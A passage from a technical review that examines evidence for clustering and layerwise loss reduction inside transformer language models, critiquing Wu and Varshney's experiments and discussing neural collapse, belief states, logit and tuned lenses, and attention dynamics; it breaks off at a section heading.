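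They had not expected the grammar clusters, but a network that only predicts well should produce something similar. Suppose that c always follows "ab" in one grammar, while c and d follow it equally often in another. The correct probabilities for c and d after "ab" are then (1, 0) in the first grammar and (0.5, 0.5) in the second, so the output head needs a different vector for each. Prompts from the two grammars have the same next-token label whenever c comes next, but their combined labels still differ.

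Wu and Varshney also tested the mechanism in their derivation. For each validation sequence, they computed the weights that the dual form gives to past training examples in the attention and feed-forward parts. They then counted how many of the ten most heavily weighted examples had the same label as the validation sequence, and did the same for the ten least heavily weighted. Chance is 10% for the grammar label, since there are ten grammars, and about 2% for the combined label. In most layers, the top ten exceeded chance by a growing margin during training. The bottom ten showed the opposite trend.

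This result is weaker support than it seems. Wu and Varshney left the next-token label out of this check because the other two labels had clustered better, so the check does not directly test whether heavily weighted examples share a next token. The weights are dot products, which tend to be high between vectors in the same cluster, so some agreement was likely once k-means had found clusters. Ten examples are also a tiny part of the sum that makes up a layer's output. A full record of 174 epochs would contain more than 59,000 sequences, and all ten top examples could be the same sequence from different epochs.

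The grammar clusters also have a simpler possible explanation. Strings from the same regular expression share symbols and word order, so their vectors might be close just because the strings look alike.

### Task clusters without task labels

Wu and Varshney (Findings of NAACL, 2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, designed an experiment that separates what a text looks like from what it requires. They made up 50 tasks, each consisting of five pairs of symbols, such as g → m. A training sequence consists of an instruction, an input symbol and the output symbol. The instruction is a string sampled from one of up to six regular expressions for that task, and tasks have about 152 instructions on average. The training data doesn't label the task.

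The network must infer the task from the instruction to predict the right output, because the input alone does not determine it. Inputs and outputs come from a vocabulary of 25 symbols, so an input belongs to about ten tasks on average. Because no two tasks share an input-output pair, each of those tasks gives the input a different output.

The main network had six layers and 23 million weights. Wu and Varshney clustered its vectors at the input symbol, the position that predicts the output. The clusters matched the task labels more closely as training progressed, and the match tended to be better in higher layers. By the end of training, agreement was high for both training instructions and new ones. Instructions for the same task grouped together even when they came from different regular expressions, which similarity between the strings would not explain. Results were similar across three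 random seeds and for networks with vectors of 32 and 2,048 numbers.

Wu and Varshney also built hard cases by changing one symbol in some training instructions and assigning the altered versions to a new task with the same inputs but different outputs. They compare this to changing "initial" to "secondary" in an instruction to return the initial letter of a list. The altered instructions mostly ended up in different clusters from the originals. This is the best evidence in either study that the clusters depend on what the network has to predict, but it comes from training examples, so the network may have memorised the exceptions.

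Their k-means scores may be somewhat inflated, because they told the algorithm the true number of clusters and first compressed the vectors with t-SNE, which can exaggerate clusters, whenever this improved the result. A second check on the uncompressed vectors avoids both problems. They found the training vectors nearest to each new instruction, and the share of these that came from the same task rose sharply during training. A vote among the ten nearest neighbours also came to predict the output with high accuracy.

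Accuracy stayed near zero for the first few epochs and then climbed abruptly. Wu and Varshney suggest that the network first learned to identify tasks and then to solve them. Over all of training, the correlation between clustering and accuracy generally increased with depth, reaching more than 0.6. This is only weak evidence that clustering helps the network do the tasks, because both improve during training and would correlate even if neither caused the other.

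For a more realistic test, they took 16 tasks in ordinary English, such as translating a word from French or naming a country's capital, and had ChatGPT write 50 versions of each instruction. They ran the resulting 8,800 prompts through five open language models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. F1 scores for task identity ranged from 0.89 for GPT-J-6B to 0.96 for LLaMA-7B, across models with and without instruction tuning. But "task" here meant one of only three broad categories (translation, linguistic and knowledge), whose instructions also differ in wording, and the scores come from the best-scoring layer. With a much finer label, which combined the original task description with the specific question and answer, the three LLaMA models still scored at least 0.93. GPT-J-6B scored only 0.47 and its instruction-tuned version 0.17, so language models do not generally form such fine-grained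 clusters.

Wu and Varshney tried two applications, both in the synthetic setting. In the first, they trained a network to predict the task's identity from the instruction before training it on the tasks themselves. It learned the tasks faster, and reached higher accuracy, than a network first trained on the instructions alone. In the second, they simulated the removal of toxic behaviour by changing the outputs of a few tasks. Retraining the whole network made this change perfectly but lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 21 percentage points. A small linear switch that read the last layer's vector and sent only the affected tasks to a new output head reduced that drop to 8.7 points. These results show that task identity is useful for prediction and easy to read from the vectors, but they can be explained without assuming that the network has clustering as a separate objective.

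### Clustering as a consequence of the loss

Research on classifiers offers a well-developed alternative to a clustering objective. In 2020, Papyan and two colleagues described a pattern called neural collapse in image classifiers trained until their loss approached zero. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four parts:

- The final vectors of all examples in a class converge to the class average.
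- The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible.
- Each class's row in the output head lines up with that class's average.
- The output head comes to choose the class whose average is nearest.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages becomes $-1/(C-1)$. For three classes, the angles are 120 degrees. The training objective is ordinary cross-entropy, as in next-token prediction, with no term for clustering.

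Language modelling meets none of the usual conditions for neural collapse. The perfect arrangement for $C$ classes requires vectors with at least $C-1$ entries, but vocabularies have far more tokens than the vectors have entries. Some tokens are much more common than others, and training normally stops well before the loss approaches zero. The same text can also continue in different ways. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, begin "Once upon a time", and a comma follows that phrase in only about three quarters of those sequences. The vector at "time" therefore belongs to several next-token classes, and no network could separate them completely.

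Wu and Papyan trained many transformers on TinyStories to see how much of the pattern holds. The networks had 3.4 to 205 million parameters, 1 to 12 layers, and a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. In larger and longer-trained networks, vectors with the same next token (a class) were less spread out relative to the distance between classes. The class averages were also spread more evenly over a sphere, and the output head's prediction more often matched the token whose class average was nearest. The rows of the output head did not line up with the class averages. Each measure that improved was correlated with lower loss on new text.

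Network size could explain that correlation, so Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of one two-layer network that differed only in the order of the training data. Tighter classes still correlated with lower loss, but only weakly, accounting for about 19% of its variation (p = 0.0485). Agreement with the nearest-average rule accounted for 49%. These correlations would be expected if grouping helps prediction, but they do not establish the direction of cause.

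Wu and Papyan found that making a network wider tightened its classes more than making it deeper. If each layer moved vectors a little closer to their clusters, one might expect extra layers to matter more. The result is at most mild evidence against this step-by-step clustering, since a shallow network can take larger steps.

Clusters can even appear in a mathematical model that has no layers. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, treat the final vector of every context as a free quantity and choose the vectors and the output head together to minimise

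$$\mathcal{L}(WH) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert H\rVert^2 .$$

Here $W$ is the output head, each column of $H$ is one context's vector, $\mathcal{L}$ is the next-token loss, and $\lambda$ sets a small penalty on size. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the directions of the vectors come to depend mainly on which tokens can follow which contexts.

Suppose the vocabulary is apple, tulip, dog and shark. Each context gets a list with a 1 for every word that can follow it and a 0 for every other word, and the average is then subtracted. "The organism that grows roots is" can be followed by apple or tulip, which gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). "The organism that has green leaves is" can be followed by the same two words, so its vector points the same way. "The organism that hunts in groups is" can be followed by dog or shark, so its vector points the opposite way.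 Contexts about plants and contexts about animals form separate clusters because the contexts within each group share the same next words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also show, in a simplified version with squared error, that training learns the broadest distinctions first.

Their theory assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, and it relies on different contexts sharing next words. Long contexts almost never repeat, so most appear in training with just one next token. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this situation with small artificial languages. In one, an input such as "dark red, small circle" always leads to the token RED_CIRCLE, and the loss treats RED_SQUARE as no more similar to it than BLUE_STAR is. Early in training, transformers nonetheless placed inputs that shared a colour or a shape closer together. After thousands of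 epochs, this structure faded and the larger networks moved toward equal separation of all eight output tokens.

Zhao and colleagues reproduced the same sequence of events in a model that only adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to length one. The model has no attention or stack of layers, so neither is needed for clusters that go beyond the next token. The likely cause is that similar inputs share words, so an update for one input changes the vectors of the others. Their experiments repeat the same data many times. Large language models are rarely trained this way, but Wu and Varshney's small networks were.

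This research suggests another explanation for a result in Wu and Varshney's instruction study. Task clusters kept improving long after accuracy on new instructions peaked at epoch 51, and Wu and Varshney took this as a sign of a strong built-in tendency to cluster. But training can still lower the next-token loss after accuracy levels off. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 doesn't change which answer the model picks, yet it cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, and better-separated vectors make that possible. Full neural collapse would eventually break up the task clusters, since one task has five different outputs, but Wu and Varshney's 200 epochs of training may have been too few to show this.

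### Why a predictor would keep track of the grammar

Identifying the grammar lowers the next-token loss, although grouping by grammar looks more like a separate objective because the loss has no term for grammar. Suppose one grammar produces "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, another does the reverse, and both are equally common. If a network ignores the grammar, its best prediction is 50–50, with an average loss of 0.69. After "aa", the first grammar has a probability of 98.8% by Bayes' rule. The best prediction is then 89% for "a", and the expected loss falls to 0.35.

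Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that any predictor that updates its memory one token at a time must group histories by their whole future. They assign two histories to the same predictive state if each possible continuation has the same probability after both. These states are the smallest set of groups that allows the best possible prediction at every later step. Grouping histories only by the next token would eventually make the predictor less accurate.

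Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers make these finer distinctions. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer holds a belief state, a list $\eta$ of probabilities for the hidden states, and updates it after each token $x$ by

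$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} .$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Their simplest example repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit is next. After "10", the observer cannot tell whether the next digit is a fixed 0 or a fixed 1. Both histories give 50–50 odds for the next digit, so a network that grouped only by next-token prediction could merge them. But if that digit is 0, the histories become "010", which must continue with 0, and "100", which must continue with 1.

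Shai and colleagues' main test of this point used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. An ideal observer of this process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear map could recover these states from the network's vectors. Distances between the recovered states closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), and matched differences in next-token prediction much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network grouped histories by more than their next-token predictions, even though it was trained only on next-token loss.

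Shai and colleagues recovered the full structure only when they combined the vectors from all layers. The final layer alone did not contain it, which makes sense if the network discards distinctions that the output head does not need. They acknowledge that the theory applies less directly to transformers, which can attend to earlier tokens and do not have to carry everything forward. Their processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and they did not test whether the network uses the belief states to make its predictions.

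Later work extends the idea toward real language. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), several hidden processes generate the text together, and the network keeps a separate belief state for each in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes how a transformer could be built to approximate belief updates over $t$ tokens with a number of layers that grows only as $\log t$. Belief updating could therefore fit within a single forward pass, but this result does not show that trained models use the method.

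In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in text that reads much like ordinary English. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea nudged its internal vectors in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. A linear map from the new model's internal vectors identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma's probabilities and about 12.5% for chance.

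The new transformer's average vectors for the eight directions also reflected the ring. Jerpelea used only text from before the first change of direction, so that traces of a neighbouring direction could not create the pattern. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted best. The true order did not stand out in a control network whose training text had jumped between the eight directions at random. The hidden variable provided only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token (the loss is also measured in nats), so even a weak clue to what comes next can organise a network's vectors. Jerpelea ran no causal tests, and the ring accounted for only 38% of the variation among the averages.

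Next-token loss can thus explain both the next-token clusters and the grammar clusters without a second objective. Ruling out a second objective would require a test in which clustering conflicts with prediction.

### Nearest neighbours in natural text

Wu and Varshney cite nearest-neighbour language models as evidence that clustering also occurs in models of real text. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained transformer over its 103-million-token Wikipedia training set, and stored the vector at every position along with the token that came next. To predict a new token, they found the 1,024 stored vectors nearest to the current one and let each vote for its token, with closer vectors counting more. They then mixed the result with the transformer's own prediction:

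$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{transformer}} .$$

This reduced perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training, equivalent to a drop in loss from 2.93 to 2.78. Different contexts with similar continuations must therefore have nearby vectors often enough to be useful. Exact repetition of phrases does not explain the improvement, since mixing in a model based on short word sequences lowered perplexity by only about 0.2. The neighbours helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

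The best mixture on Wikipedia gave the neighbours a weight of only 0.25. The result therefore shows that they add information the output head misses, without showing that they predict better on their own. Wu and Varshney describe it more strongly, as neighbour-based prediction matching or beating the regular forward pass.

Khandelwal and colleagues also compared vectors from different points in the last layer. The transformer alone had a perplexity of 17.96 on validation text. Adding the vectors entering the final feed-forward part lowered this to 16.06, while adding the network's final output lowered it only to 17.07. If every step moved vectors closer to others with the same next token, the final output should have worked best. They suggest that the feed-forward part may do more of the prediction while attention does more to represent the context.

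Some of the improvement has little to do with clusters. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) traces it to three causes: predicting from a different internal vector than the output head uses, searching for neighbours approximately instead of exactly, and adjusting how much more weight the closest neighbours get. Applying these findings to an ordinary language model improved it without any stored examples.

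## Loss and vector length across the layers of pretrained models

Layerwise descent is the easiest sense of inner optimisation to check, because anyone can run an open model and inspect its intermediate vectors. Wu and Varshney did this for three pretrained models and reported that the next-token loss falls with depth while the token representation grows longer. Other researchers have found both trends in other models. However, both can occur without an optimiser, and the way Wu and Varshney chose their samples would by itself produce some fall in loss.

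### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A middle layer makes no prediction of its own, so a researcher has to choose a way of turning its vector into probabilities. The simplest is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and output head $W_U$ directly to the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

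$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the top prediction often makes sense well before the final layer. After "GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer's prediction completes the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers change this to the correct "autoregressive".

Nostalgebraist gives two reasons for such gradual change, neither of which involves an objective inside the network. Layers add to one running vector, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, also favours spreading a change over many layers. For example, moving the vector by 12 units incurs a penalty of 144 if one layer does it with a weight of 12, but only 12 if twelve layers with weights of 1 each move it by one unit.

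The change is sometimes abrupt. Nostalgebraist also gave GPT-2 a text containing the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed this answer only in the very last layers.

The logit lens hardly works on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often the current input token in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favours some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the average probabilities it gave to tokens and the model's own was 4 to 5 bits. KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they agree. By comparison, the same measure was only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times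 larger than the other.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for this by fitting a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

They fit the lens to reproduce the model's own final probabilities rather than the true next token, so that learning anything beyond what the model has learned would not improve the fit. To check that the lens relies on information the model uses, they erased single directions from the vectors of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The directions that most affected the lens also tended to affect the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

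With the tuned lens, perplexity falls with depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B. This is better evidence for layerwise descent than Wu and Varshney's, because Belrose and colleagues used a random sample of 16.4 million tokens and did not discard the ones that the models predicted badly. But almost any deep network would show a falling loss under this measurement, because at each layer a single linear map has to stand in for all the layers that remain. In a 32-layer model, that is 27 layers at layer 5 and only two at layer 30.

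### A small push downhill at every layer

A more direct test is to compare what each layer adds with the gradient of the loss. Belrose and colleagues base theirs on an argument that Jastrzębski and colleagues made in 2017 about image classifiers. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss from applying the output head to the vector $h$, and let $F_j$ be what layer $j$ adds. If the additions are small, the loss at the end is roughly

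$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j \ge i} F_j(h_j) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(h_j).$$

Training lowers the final loss, so it tends to make the dot product between each layer's update and the loss gradient negative. Each layer then moves the vector somewhat in a direction that lowers the loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues call this iterative inference, and it follows from ordinary training of any network whose layers add their outputs to the vector.

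Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's addition and the loss gradient in Pythia 6.9B. It was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, but its absolute value never exceeded 0.05. They argue that the cosines are still much further from zero than chance would explain, because they treated each text of 2,048 tokens as one vector of 8.4 million numbers, and only 5% of cosines between random vectors with that many dimensions fall below −0.0006.

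However, the alignment is very weak compared with gradient descent, where each step has a cosine of −1 with the gradient. A cosine of −0.05 means that the addition is 87 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent and only 0.25% of its squared length lies along the gradient. By Shoji and colleagues' formula, a preconditioner would have to stretch some directions at least 1,600 times as much as others to turn the gradient into this step. Part of this misalignment is unavoidable, because the gradient depends on the next token, which no layer has seen. The result still shows only that layers tend to lower the loss, not that they follow its gradient.

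Belrose and colleagues also removed each of the model's 32 layers in turn. Removing the first ruined the model's predictions, but removing any other barely raised the perplexity. One would expect this if the layers make many small changes, whether or not those changes are part of an optimisation.

### Two versions of the falling loss

Wu and Varshney used test texts from Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) and 1 Billion Words (news articles). They kept texts of at least ten words and looked at predictions from the fifth position onward. They published two versions of the experiment, reading the middle layers differently and discarding different cases in each.

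| | Preprint, March 2024 | ACL version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a middle layer | output head alone | last layer, then output head |
| Cases discarded | final loss above 10 | final loss above 1 |
| GPT-2 | loss falls | no obvious fall |
| LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B | loss falls | loss falls |

Wu and Varshney attribute the lack of a fall in the ACL version to GPT-2's small size and its starting weights, but the same model shows a fall in the preprint. The difference must come from the measurement. One likely cause is that the last layer learned to process vectors from the layer just before it and may handle earlier ones badly.

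The comparison of model sizes also appears to misstate the size of GPT-2. Both versions of the paper give it 1.5 billion parameters, but they count 11 layers without the last, which fits the 12-layer GPT-2. The one with 1.5 billion parameters has 48 layers. An appendix to the preprint also lists GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers, so Wu and Varshney evidently used the smallest GPT-2. It is about 60 times smaller than LLaMA-7B and also differs from it in design and training data, and any of these differences could affect the curve.

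The fall in loss that the preprint reports for GPT-2 is doubtful for another reason. Wu and Varshney discarded samples with a final loss above 10, which left only 398 of 2,279 Wikitext samples and 929 of 5,000 news samples for GPT-2. For LLaMA-13B they kept 1,749 and 3,690. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so a working GPT-2 would not exceed 10 on four fifths of ordinary text. The preprint's equation for the loss leaves out the final normalisation, which may explain the high losses. Without it, long vectors produce extreme scores, and the loss becomes very large whenever the top guess is wrong. If Wu and Varshney computed the loss as the equation says, their GPT-2 curve describes an unusual minority of cases, with the loss calculated in a way that doesn't suit the model.

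Choosing cases by their final loss also helps to create a downward curve. Suppose the loss starts at 4 and each of four layers raises or lowers it by 1 at random. The average over all 16 possible paths is 4 at every layer. If we keep only the five paths that end at 2 or below, the average falls steadily from 4 to 3.4, 2.8, 2.2 and 1.6, even though no layer tends to lower the loss.

The ACL version selects cases more strictly, because it requires a loss below 1, which means that the model gave the true token a probability of at least 37%. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the LLaMA models, because GPT-2 showed no clear fall under the same rule and the tuned lens finds a fall in other models without any such rule. But Wu and Varshney's plots cannot show how much of the fall selection caused, a problem that plotting every case would have avoided.

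### Why the vectors grow longer

Wu and Varshney also measured the length of the token representation after each layer except the last, which they treat as part of the predictor. For GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, the vector never became shorter in 92.4% of sequences, and it did not shorten in 99.3% of individual steps from one layer to the next. The lowest share of sequences was 73.4%, for LLaMA-13B on news text, though the vector still did not shorten in 99.0% of individual steps.

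The paper compares these figures with a chance level of $2^{-n}$ for $n$ layers, which assumes that a vector is as likely to shrink as to grow at each step. For GPT-2, the chance level is $2^{-11}$, or 0.05%. The paper concludes that the growth in vector length may indicate a special optimisation trajectory.

This chance level is wrong for a network that adds to its vectors. If a layer adds $u$ to $h$, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, the new squared length is

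$$\lVert h+u \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2 + 2\lVert h \rVert \lVert u \rVert \cos\theta .$$

Let $h$ have length 10 and $u$ length 3, with angle θ between them. The squared length of $h + u$ is 100 + 9 + 60 cos θ, so adding $u$ shortens the vector only if cos θ is below −0.15. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Since −0.15 is about four standard deviations below the mean, a random step would shorten the vector about once in 60,000 times. After eleven random steps of length 3, more than 99% of vectors would never have shrunk, compared with the 92.4% that Wu and Varshney found in GPT-2.

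The right baseline depends on the size of the steps. A random step of length 0.1 would shorten the same vector about 44% of the time, which is close to the 50% that Wu and Varshney assumed. They would have had to measure how much each layer adds to know whether the growth is surprising.

Their theoretical explanation does not help. They simplify a layer to a single matrix $W$, with input $x$ and output $y = Wx$, and prove that $y$ is at least as long as $x$ if

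$$\sum_i \lambda_i a_i b_i \ge \sum_i a_i b_i .$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are coordinates of $x$. The left side equals the squared length of $y$ and the right side equals the squared length of $x$, so the condition only restates the conclusion. Wu and Varshney report that matrices built from GPT-2 always meet the condition. This confirms that these simplified layers lengthen vectors but does not explain why.

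The growth in length also doesn't match their reason for looking at it. They took the idea from L2 regularisation, which optimisers use to keep parameters small, but the token representations get larger.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, say that the running vector can be expected to grow in networks that normalise only the copy each layer reads. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that the vector grew rapidly while the layers' additions to it grew more slowly. Relative to the vector, the additions became sharply smaller around the middle of the network and larger again only in the last few layers.

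The final normalisation removes the vector's overall length, so the prediction depends mainly on its direction. Adding 3 units at a right angle turns a vector of length 10 by 17 degrees, but turns one of length 30 by only 6 degrees. The prediction can therefore change less in later layers just because the vector is longer, which can look like an optimiser converging.

Training affects the path that vectors take through the layers. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and followed the last token's vector through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. The paths formed a tight bundle and were well described by a shared rotation and stretching, plus a random part whose variance grew by about 20% per layer. In a copy of the model with random weights, the paths were straight and almost parallel, and this description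 did not fit.

Wu and Varshney also noticed that almost all samples follow a similar path, and took this as another possible sign of a special optimisation trajectory. But Sarfati and colleagues found that strings of random tokens follow nearly the same path as text from *Walden*, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. The movement common to both therefore cannot be progress toward the next token of a particular text.

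### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

In gradient descent, each step depends on where the previous one ended. In the square-root example, the third step adds 0.06 to the guess. If we skip the second step, the third adds 0.13 instead, because it starts further from the answer, where the slope is steeper.

Csordás and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the additions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed these additions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though the layers in the second half mattered about as much for the model's output. The layers in the second half also had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, apart from a few at the very top.

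From the middle of the network onward, the logit lens's top five predictions increasingly matched the model's final ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network refines the current prediction through mostly independent adjustments. Such adjustments can lower the loss, but they do not fit descent well, because in descent later steps should make up for a missing one. The evidence is not decisive, since an optimiser that took very small steps would also change little if one were missing.

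To test whether a deeper model does anything new with its extra layers, they also fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model appears to spread a similar computation over more, smaller steps. An optimiser with a smaller step size would produce this pattern, but so would any computation that weight decay had spread across the layers.

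*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defines effective depth as the layer at which the model switches to refining its prediction. Models with more layers switched later, but at a roughly constant share of their total depth. This share was no higher in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, which suggests that such models reason better by using more tokens rather than by computing more within each forward pass.

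Where the switch happens depends heavily on the measure. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, Hu and colleagues put it at 73% of the depth if it is defined as the point where additions start to reinforce the running vector. The figure is 91% if the switch is where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum, and 94% if it is where more than 30% of the top five guesses match. The refining phase therefore covers about a quarter of the network by the first measure, but only the last few layers by the other two. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL measure puts the switch at 7% on GSM8K but at 75% and 89% on two other sets of problems.

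Studies also disagree about whether harder predictions take more layers, as they might if the network kept improving an answer until it was good enough. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared mathematics problems of different difficulty, or questions that needed different numbers of facts. Hu and colleagues found no sign of it when they compared everyday sentence completion with competition mathematics. The reason may be how large models learn rather than a limit of the architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers in the few examples they examined.

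Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four open models and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that function words such as "the" became the top prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. In answers of several tokens, the first token took more layers than the rest. They describe this as guessing and then refining. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early guesses.

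Some of this pattern may not reflect how much work a prediction needs. If the early guesses are usually common words, some will be right just because the answer is a common word. The early guesses also depend on the lens. A tuned lens with little information about the text can best match the model's average output by favouring common tokens, whereas nostalgebraist's logit lens often gave odd early guesses such as "Garland". Gupta and colleagues say their checks on the lens confirm that the early guesses reflect information in those layers.

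In their most useful experiment, which does not need a lens, they ran Pythia 6.9B on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. They replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a different task, labelling a sentence "positive" or "negative". When they made the swap in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. Swaps in later layers made it answer "positive" or "negative" instead, with a fairly sharp transition between the two behaviours.

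This comes close to the test of recovery that Flint's definition requires. The apparent recovery in the early layers may only mean that the network had not yet written the type of answer into the vector, so the swap destroyed little and later attention layers could still read the letters from the prompt. Once the wrong type of answer was in place, the remaining layers did not correct it. Gupta and colleagues also counted any of the four letters as a success, so the experiment does not show that the network recovered the right answer.

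### Running the same layers again

If a layer improved the prediction from wherever it started, applying it again should usually help. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried this on pretrained models without changing any weights. They first ran a block of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times in a row, trying every possible first and last layer, and tested the model on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy fell for every block, sometimes almost to chance.

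Averaging the vectors from the different passes made repetition less harmful and kept the result close to what the model would normally produce. With the best block, WinoGrande accuracy rose from 68.75% to 69.53%, with an error margin of 1.3 points. The block was chosen for its score on this same test, so some gain was likely. On GSM8K, which wasn't used to choose the block, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.0%, with a margin of 1.2 points. Results for Llama 3 8B were mixed, with accuracy falling slightly on three of the five tests. Most of the gains were within the error margins, although random noise of the same size as the changes did slightly worse than repetition on most tests.

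The failure of plain repetition counts against the idea that each layer is a general-purpose step that lowers the loss from any starting point. The layers could still be a sequence of specialised steps, each fitted to the vectors that normally reach it. For example, a learned optimiser might take a large step that works once but overshoots if repeated.

Training a network with repeated layers from the start avoids this mismatch. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Thinking Transformer*, trained models with 162 million parameters in which every other layer could run several times. Running these layers four times for every token raised the average score on a set of standard tests only from 40.4 to 40.7 and took two and a half times as much computation. A version that chose which tokens to process again and learned a different weighting for each pass reached 42.1 with less computation.

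## Token clustering in the mathematics of attention and in trained models

Geshkovski and colleagues proved that, in a simplified form of attention, a quantity called the interaction energy rises at every moment. This energy is a single number computed from all the token representations in a text, and it is highest when they are identical. A language model with identical token representations could not predict well, so maximising the energy would conflict with the training objective. Nobody has proved that each layer of a transformer must lower the next-token loss.

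### The interaction energy

The model treats the $n$ tokens as points $x_i$ on a sphere of radius one and depth as time, with a single attention head. In its simplest version the query, key and value matrices are all the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Each token then moves with the velocity

$$\dot x_i = P_i\!\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\, x_j\right), \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}.$$

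The expression in brackets is a weighted average of all the tokens, as in ordinary attention. $P_i$ removes the part of this average that points along $x_i$, which keeps the token on the sphere. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the average is weighted towards tokens similar to $x_i$. In a real network, the sizes of the learned query and key matrices largely determine $\beta$.

Every token moves toward an average of the others, so the tokens attract one another. The interaction energy measures how far this has gone:

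$$E_\beta = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,\,j} \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}}{2\beta},$$

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of tokens, including each token paired with itself.

Differentiating the energy with respect to $x_i$ gives the same weighted sum that appears in the velocity, so the velocity is the energy's gradient along the sphere, multiplied by $n^2/Z_i$. This multiplier is positive, so the energy rises until the tokens stop moving.

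It is meaningful to call this preconditioned gradient ascent because the multiplier changes only each token's speed, not its direction, whereas an unrestricted matrix could turn a gradient into any step. The model also fits Flint's definition of an optimising system, because in three or more dimensions almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at one point, and the tokens would generally still merge if something pushed them apart on the way. The model has no learned weights, so the optimisation comes from attention itself and not from training.

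### Why clusters can last

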